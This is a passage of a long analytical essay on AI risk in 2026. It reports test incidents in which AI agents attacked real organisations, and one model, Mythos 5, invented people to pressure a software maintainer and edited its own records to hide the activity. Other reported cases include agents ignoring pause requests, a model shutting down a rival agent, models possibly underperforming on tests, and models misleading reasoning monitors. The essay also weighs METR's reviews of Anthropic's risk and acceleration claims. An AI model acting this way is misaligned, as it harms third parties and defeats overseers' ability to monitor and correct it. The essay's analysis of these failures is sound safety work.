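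The research model may have stopped attacking only by luck. When Anthropic restarted it in the same way, it kept attacking in most cases. In July, the company had been somewhat reassured that the model that stopped was its most recent one.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The third case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse to test the models' full capabilities.

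UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

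The maintainer refused the code. An alert on 28 July led staff to the activity, and they ended every run within an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it said the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

It first attributed the behaviour partly to the test. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but in others it broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task within them. A follow-up investigation in October found more serious misbehaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation and report that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety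 institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attack did not fall when they changed the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

Mythos 5 appears unusually bad in this respect. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models.

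The British case also weakens Anthropic's reassurance that it found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents. In the British test, Mythos 5 hid evidence of its actions, and one agent left public offers of help, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Anthropic's statement was accurate about its four incidents, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves in general.

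### Warning shots or badly designed tests?

People who blame the tests have a good case. All the models had been told to hack something. The developers had removed safeguards, some of the tasks were practically impossible, and Anthropic's models had false information about the internet. As far as investigators could tell, Anthropic's models and those in the British test were only trying to complete their tasks. Some of OpenAI's agents did set aside their own tasks to gather access and credentials for the group, but the group had formed because agents were stuck on the test. UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and warns that a few events under very specific conditions can't establish how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

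How often AI agents go wrong depends on where they run and with which safeguards. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) records that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs in the British test, or about one in five. The two figures come from different mixtures of models and tasks, so they don't show how much any one condition contributed.

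OpenAI calls its incident a warning shot. It had reason to prefer a milder term, since this one implies that worse could follow. It argues that agents can now get around technical barriers, cooperate through unapproved channels and do dangerous things that no human directed. It also expects many outside models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. A company can correct its own tests, but those corrections don't affect models that other people have downloaded.

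The design of a test can explain why an agent had the opportunity to cause harm, but it is much less useful for explaining why the agent took that opportunity. A human security tester who discovered that the target belonged to a real company would be expected to stop and ask, whatever the instructions had said about the network. The models often had this information and continued anyway. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that releasing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was simulated.

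These were therefore warning shots, but the danger they revealed is recklessness. Even the OpenAI agents that gathered access for the group provide little evidence that models have the goal of taking over or being free of people, so Christiano's argument still has a gap between cheating and takeover. A reckless system can still do enormous damage if it is capable enough. When Amodei warned about a swarm taking over the internet, he assumed a similar degree of misalignment but greater ability.

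### What the agents lacked

The July agents were very capable at single tasks. METR (2026) noted in a June progress report that current agents can recreate some complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. At Hugging Face, the July agents spread from one machine to several clusters in about a day. Together, these abilities are enough to cause an expensive security breach almost anywhere.

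To cause a catastrophe, AI agents would have to keep going while capable people tried to stop them, and the OpenAI agents did badly at this. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, but they also blocked each other's efforts and ignored each other's requests to pause. They drew attention to themselves by crashing one of OpenAI's services. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they could end the test runs and restrict access to the model, and nothing suggests that the agents had prepared for this. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incidents look like deviations and do not come near a bounded loss of control, let alone a strict one.

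Since July, AI agents' opportunity to misbehave has shrunk in some ways and grown in others. OpenAI and the British institute have restricted internet access and added monitoring during tests. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, and that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But companies keep handing more of their own code and research to agents. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic conceded in the October filing for its share offering that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and could miss subtle misbehaviour.

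Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken argument that everything was simulated. A model can therefore mislead this type of monitor without intending to deceive anyone, if its mistaken reasoning is persuasive enough.

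Newer models behave better, though not reliably. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Those two acted harmfully only after their output had correctly described the environment as simulated. This makes the 30% hard to interpret, but it would be rash to treat it as zero, because Mythos 5's output had also described its environment as simulated when it was on the real internet.

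### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic publishes its own estimates of the chance that misaligned models will contribute to a catastrophe. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible". The estimate was still "very low" in February 2026, but in August the company raised it to "low" in a report on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The change followed troubling behaviour in tests, according to a Japanese news report by ITmedia, *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one experiment, several agents competed in a shared workspace and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

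Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do great harm, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage anyway. If these claims were independent, a mistake in one would matter little.

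In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude from the published evidence.

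Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The review is more credible because it criticised a company that had this power over it, though a deeper investigation might have moved the conclusion in either direction.

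Their doubt about detection draws on several things Anthropic itself reports. Its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. Anthropic also accepts that models may recognise tests more often than researchers think, and may deliberately do worse on them, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A clean result could therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it recognised the test.

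A finding of low risk on these grounds has an expiry date. Roughly, the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a model tries, times the chance that nobody stops it, times the chance that it is able to succeed. With invented figures:

*20% × 50% × 1% = 0.1%*

*20% × 50% × 30% = 3%*

The risk in the second line is thirty times as high only because the model is more capable. Its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. If they had kept the risk in the first line low, greater ability would matter less. Low ability protects people only until a company trains a more capable model, and companies are trying to do that as fast as they can.

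METR's agreement covered the models available in July. Anthropic has since released more capable ones, and its *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Each new model therefore needs a fresh assessment, but if the methods can't detect a higher risk, the next result could be "low" even if the risk had risen.

### Which thresholds have companies declared crossed?

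Companies' own capability thresholds (threshold 1) should show when the limits of a model's abilities are no longer reassuring. A list of the thresholds crossed so far would make the record look clearer than it is.

| Danger | Date | Company and model | What the company decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Added safeguards because it could not rule out a crossing |
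| Known biological and chemical weapons | July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Treated it as crossed, as a precaution |
| Novel biological and chemical weapons | November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed |
| Cyberattack | February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated it as crossed, as a precaution |
| Cyberattack | April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted access because of its hacking ability, without declaring a crossing |
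| AI research | August 2026 | Anthropic, models of July 2026 | Not declared crossed; METR thinks it plausibly was |

"Crossed" in the table often means only that the company could not rule a crossing out.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Reading good instructions evidently doesn't give someone a laboratory technician's practical skill. The models dated from mid-2025, the same period as the first two decisions in the table, so the companies were probably being more cautious than those models required.

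The trial can't settle much about late 2026. Models have improved a great deal since it was run, a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, and a trained biologist might gain more than a novice would. Such trials also take months to run and publish, so they will usually describe models that companies have already replaced. Meanwhile, people depend on filters that block dangerous requests, and those can fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discovered that one of its filters for chemical and biological weapons had had a gap for eleven months. It therefore raised its risk rating for known weapons, but only to "low".

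The July incidents directly tested the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and more harshly than any benchmark, because the models broke into real companies that had every reason to keep them out. Some of those companies had weak passwords or other basic flaws, so the incidents don't prove that the models could breach a well-defended power grid. But they do make OpenAI's February precaution look justified, whereas the biological precautions of 2025 still lack that kind of confirmation.

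AI research is the most disputed of the three. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it expected later models to come close to its threshold for autonomous AI research, according to a statement in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In February 2026 it rated the resulting risk "very low". METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this rating. By August the rating was "low", and Anthropic was less confident in it because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests. The company had also revised the threshold since its previous report.

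METR then spent months examining the company's data. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' findings, Cotra went further and wrote that the company seemed to have already passed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" (reproduced by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on thezvi). Anthropic wrote and revised this threshold and decides when its models have reached it, so outsiders learned of the possible crossing about four months late, and only because Anthropic had let METR see its data.

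## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Any forecast of when AI will reach some ability depends on an assumed pace of progress. If AI raises that pace, and each better model raises it again, the ability will arrive sooner. This feedback loop would shorten nearly every time estimate in the dispute. Russell's *L*, the time left before loss of control, could be much shorter than past progress suggests.

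### Faster code, faster researchers, faster progress

People who say that AI is speeding up AI research may mean that staff write code faster, that they get more research done, or that the models improve faster, and the figures for these differ widely. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before.

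Coding is only part of the job, which explains some of the difference. Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The four hours of coding shrink to 24 minutes, so the day's work takes 4 hours 24 minutes, and the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's output, because reading results and deciding what to try next would take as long as before.

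Researchers can get around this limit by changing how they work, for example by having agents build ten versions of an idea instead of one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what the eightfold rise in code implies under several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

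The 12-fold figure is weaker still. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it comes mostly from informal Slack polls, and METR gave it very little weight because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not a company-wide acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter reading of such claims, under which a company made four times as productive by AI should be just as happy to lose the AI and have its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passes.

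OpenAI asked its researchers about a somewhat similar trade. Its *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a crude estimate based on a hypothetical answer, but it is far below 12.

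More productive researchers also need not mean faster progress, because they have to test their ideas on chips. Imagine a laboratory that can run 100 experiments a month and already has 100 worth running. If its staff become twice as productive, they prepare 200 experiments and still run 100. They gain only by choosing better ones or making each one cheaper. Economists often represent a partial limit of this kind with a formula such as

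*pace of progress = √(researchers' output × computing power)*

With computing power unchanged, four times the output doubles the pace, and 12 times the output gives 3.5 times the pace. These figures depend on the assumption that the pace rises with the square root of output. If experiments were the only limit, even a 12-fold gain in output would not raise the pace.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

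METR had to look at Anthropic's models and the data behind them to learn whether progress itself has sped up. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews. They also saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcounts, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

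METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

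Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The METR staff who worked on the project disagreed among themselves, but most share this view. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because growth in compute had not sped up. Rodriguez, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives the other obvious candidates as a hiring spree, a trove of new data and a research breakthrough. These may have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they explain why it lasted. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone would bring Anthropic to 1.8 times its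 old pace.

The timing fits, since the scores began to climb faster around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found very promising directions only because people could have Claude try ten ideas and see what worked.

Claude still works mainly as an assistant. By Anthropic's count, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in the year and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data or new algorithms that would halt progress in the next 12 months, and found none. But it changed its mind about these limits several times as it learned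 more, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements and the details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and that its conclusions depended on it.

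Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger. The argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement about the most important part. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion on this.

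In one case, we can compare what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private data, METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public wording was defensible, but readers could easily have thought it meant a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

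### Other explanations for the steeper line

Some critics think METR's graph shows an acceleration, but a smaller one than it first appears. Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run. Larger runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for that jump, the scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gets a similar result by redrawing the graph as a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep.

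Another objection is that something other than coding agents may have caused the speedup. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores then began to rise about twice as fast and kept doing so. Nobody credited this to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

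This is a serious problem for the public version of METR's argument. If OpenAI's progress stayed faster without help from agents, then the fact that Anthropic's also stayed faster is not good evidence that agents were the cause. Another of METR's results is also consistent with a different cause. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR says this could be because Anthropic had been catching up, or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It thinks AI has since become the main cause, but little of the evidence for that change is public.

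METR has addressed some of these objections. It repeated the analysis with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Rodriguez reports that nearly all were close to two. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that it could publish, and were never the main reason for its conclusion. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other companies, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

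The published evidence therefore supports some acceleration, probably between 1.4 and 2 times. Support for the 80% attributed to AI is much weaker. It is also unclear how far the acceleration extends. Epoch AI, a research group, earlier found faster progress on three measures that mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A fourth measure, on which models had no outside tools, showed no clear change. But benchmarks can miss progress. METR notes that AI's mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

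### Time horizons

METR's other well-known measurement, the time horizon, uses only public models and none of Anthropic's internal data. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. It describes the difficulty of the work, and the model may finish much faster than a person would.

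In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In January 2026, the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's developers, reported a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By November, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

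If that rate continued, the horizon after *t* months would be

*27 hours × 2^(t ÷ 3.6)*

In a year the horizon would double 3.3 times and reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. With a doubling time of four months, it would double three times and reach 216 hours. After two years the gap would be wider, with horizons of about 2,740 and 1,730 hours, and only the faster rate would have passed a year of full-time work, which is roughly 2,000 hours. The slower rate is plausible, since the rise from one hour to 27 over 20 months works out to a doubling every 4.2 months, though METR changed the tasks in between.

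Rob Wiblin gives four reasons to be careful with these numbers. METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, coding is only part of research, METR times people who are unfamiliar with the project, and a 50% success rate is low.

**Clean tasks.** A benchmark task comes with clear instructions and a way to score the result, but much of the difficulty of real work is finding out what to do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's figures with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the horizons are much shorter in practice. At OpenAI in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates and its agents may not have been the models METR tested, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap.

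Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Still, OpenAI's agents improved quickly, from completing 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March to 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Performance on real research therefore lags well behind performance on the benchmark, but it is also improving.

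**AI speeds up only part of research.** The average covers large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. A researcher can hand over the monitoring and still be needed for the rest, so the speed of research increasingly depends on the slow parts.

METR's testers were new to the code, so they spent much of their time learning how it works. If an employee who already knows the code would need a third of the time, METR's 27 hours would equal nine hours of that employee's work. This would lower the current figure, but it would not change the doubling time if the ratio stays the same.

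**Half of the attempts fail.** If a project consists of five such tasks in a row and any failure ruins it, the chance of completing it is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. Someone has to notice each failure and start again. This takes much less effort when a computer can check the result than when only an experienced person can, so the same horizon is far more useful in mathematics than in management.

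### Choosing the right experiment

If chips limit the number of experiments a laboratory can run, progress depends on choosing good ones. If AI chose well enough to double what the laboratory got from each experiment, the effect would be like doubling its chips for experiments. But in Anthropic's small test, the model rarely improved on directions that staff thought they had chosen well, so human judgement still mattered a great deal.

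Anthropic also kept increasing the computing power it used for training as its progress accelerated, although faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. METR's result therefore does not show how fast progress would be if training runs stopped growing. AI that proposes better algorithms would also still need chips to run the experiments that test them.

### Work with no clear score

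AI research also involves managing projects over months, so evidence from other messy work is relevant. An AI that manages as badly as the one that ran the Stockholm café could speed up a research group without being able to run one.

The Remote Labor Index, the freelance test Christiano cited, gives a better idea of the trend. By his account, the share of jobs AI did acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

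Such a fast rise is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is improving only at work a computer can check. But a freelance project has a client's brief and a finished product, so it is much more clearly defined than running a business. The best agent also still fails more often than it succeeds.

### Has the threshold been crossed?

Threshold 2 requires only that AI measurably speeds up AI research. Anthropic has very probably crossed it. Even on sceptical readings of its scores, progress is 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as before, and if AI accounts for just half of the extra pace, it makes progress 20% to 30% faster. The main objection, from nostalgebraist, is that late gains from reasoning training could in principle explain most of the steeper trend. The timing, the interviews, the rise in work that Claude completes from start to finish, and METR's judgement of unpublished evidence all count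 against that explanation. OpenAI has probably crossed the threshold too, but no outsider has published a comparable assessment of its overall pace.

Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is higher. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Rodriguez reports that in the latest version, the company says it has crossed the threshold, given the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic had planned to have much stronger protection against theft by this point, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. It had said only that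 it was evaluating what crossing the threshold implies.

A doubled pace is different from a runaway, in which each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last because AI does more of the work each time. Whether a runaway happens depends on how much each generation adds to the research effort and how much harder the next one is to build.

Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the total research effort, and the first takes 12 months to develop. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. AI speeds up research in both cases, since each generation would take longer without it, but the time between generations keeps shrinking only in the first case.

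Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages to see which ones METR's findings support. More capable AI must add a lot of research labour, that labour must increase the total research effort despite limited computing power, and that effort must produce more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. A doubled pace is evidence against the strictest view of the second stage, that limited compute cancels out any gain from labour, but compute could still become the limit later. The third stage looks slightly stronger than before. He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an explosion of progress will follow.

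This seems about right. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, and several forecasters shortened their timelines after reading METR's report. But one doubling is not enough to tell whether the next will come sooner or later. Better evidence of compounding would be a pace that keeps rising while computing power grows as before. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently increased again, and lists them among the reasons its estimate of a twofold speed-up may be too low.

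## Will AI be made controllable before it becomes uncontrollable?

A faster pace of AI research shortens *L*, the time left before loss of control. Whether we have crossed threshold 3, the time shortfall, also depends on *S*, the time still needed to solve control. Nobody knows *L* or *S*, so "we have passed the point" can only mean that *L* is probably shorter than *S*. A simple model can calculate that probability from guesses about the two times.

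### Two waiting times

Suppose uncontrollable AI and a working solution each have a constant chance of arriving in any month, whatever has happened before, and neither affects the other. The time until each arrives is called an exponential waiting time, and its median fully determines its probability distribution. A median of two years means a 50% chance that the event comes within two years and, if it does not, a 50% chance that it comes in the next two.

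An event with a median of *m* years happens at a rate of ln 2 ÷ *m* per year, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Call the rate for danger *a* and the rate for a solution *b*. The probability density of danger arriving at time *t* is *a*e^(−*at*), and the chance that no solution has arrived by then is e^(−*bt*). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible times gives

*P(danger first) = ∫ a·e^(−at)·e^(−bt) dt = a ÷ (a + b)*

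Substituting the medians for the rates cancels ln 2 and leaves

*P(danger first) = median time to a solution ÷ (median time to danger + median time to a solution)*

| Median time to uncontrollable AI | Median time to a solution | Chance that danger comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 years | 80% |
| 4 years | 8 years | 67% |
| 8 years | 8 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 8 years | 44% |

The medians are invented, but two years is not extreme. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, on the current trajectory, corresponds to a median of about 1.7 years. In this model, we have passed the point if the last column is above 50%. Someone who believes the bottom row can truthfully say that we haven't, though a 44% chance is still worrying.

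The second row shows the effect of a slowdown that adds two years to the median time to danger. A guaranteed two-year halt, with safety work continuing, gives almost the same result. There is an 84% chance that no solution arrives during the halt. If none does, the chance that danger comes first is 80%, as before, so the overall chance is 84% × 80%, or about 67%.

The model leaves out several important factors, including that AI may speed up safety work as well as capabilities. If AI halves both medians in the first row, the chance that danger comes first stays at 80%, because it depends only on their ratio. If AI halves only the time to danger, the chance rises to 89%. So AI improves the odds only if it speeds up safety work more than capabilities.

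The time until AI becomes uncontrollable and the time needed to make it controllable also depend on each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative enough to make extra time useful. If he is right, a halt in 2023 would have lengthened both times, while a halt now would mainly lengthen the time until AI becomes uncontrollable.

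"Solved" is also a matter of degree, since a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. There may also be no solution, and if we give that a 20% chance, the 44% in the bottom row becomes 56%. Danger coming first would not guarantee a catastrophe, because an AI that nobody could stop might still behave well.

### How close is a solution?

The companies' own researchers don't claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic has no plan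 yet for aligning superintelligence. These statements are fairly strong evidence that the problem is unsolved, because both companies were preparing to sell shares and had a reason to sound more confident.

Pachocki describes two main ways to train a model to behave well. The first is to have another AI grade the model's actions against a written set of principles and reward it accordingly. This works well on average, but it depends on the training having covered the right situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed their training not to manipulate people into giving them access, but they broke into computers instead, which was just as clearly against the spirit of that training.

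The second is to build on what the model absorbed from human writing, for example by adding examples of good conduct or strengthening a decent character that the model can already imitate. But later training on very hard tasks can gradually undo this. The model still produces thoughts that sound aligned, but it distorts them until they permit whatever achieves the goal. Mythos 5 did something like this when it reasoned that the real internet was a simulation.

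Since neither method is dependable, developers need to be able to check the result. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In training, the company rewards the final result and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

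Interpretability research tries to look inside the model instead. Anthropic has already used such methods to estimate how much a model's behaviour in tests depended on its recognising that it was being tested, according to Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). But researchers can explain only fragments of how a model works, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei lists interpretability among the areas that most need the extra time he is asking for. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also note that "detection is not prevention", since researchers who found a bad motive would still have to remove it.

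The index grades nine companies on how they prepare for extreme risks. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The seven reviewers include Russell, so the panel was not neutral. Its evidence ends in early June, before the July incidents, and the grades don't measure how hard AI is to control. But they do suggest that if one company found a working solution, the others would not quickly adopt it as standard practice. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

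Roughly 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022 but still few for an industry of this size. That supports Russell's complaint about the companies' priorities.

### The case that alignment is going well enough

Some researchers think alignment is proving much easier than they feared. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. A month later Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

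Their first reason is that language models learn from human writing. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever understand human values, since the systems of the day learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Today's models grasp those values before anyone starts to align them. Even Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers it increasingly unlikely that this first stage of training, on human writing, would by itself create a coherent misaligned AI. He is concerned about the later stage, when rewarding a model for results on long tasks in the world may favour agents that gather resources and power. He had earlier put the chance of this being catastrophic at 20–25%.

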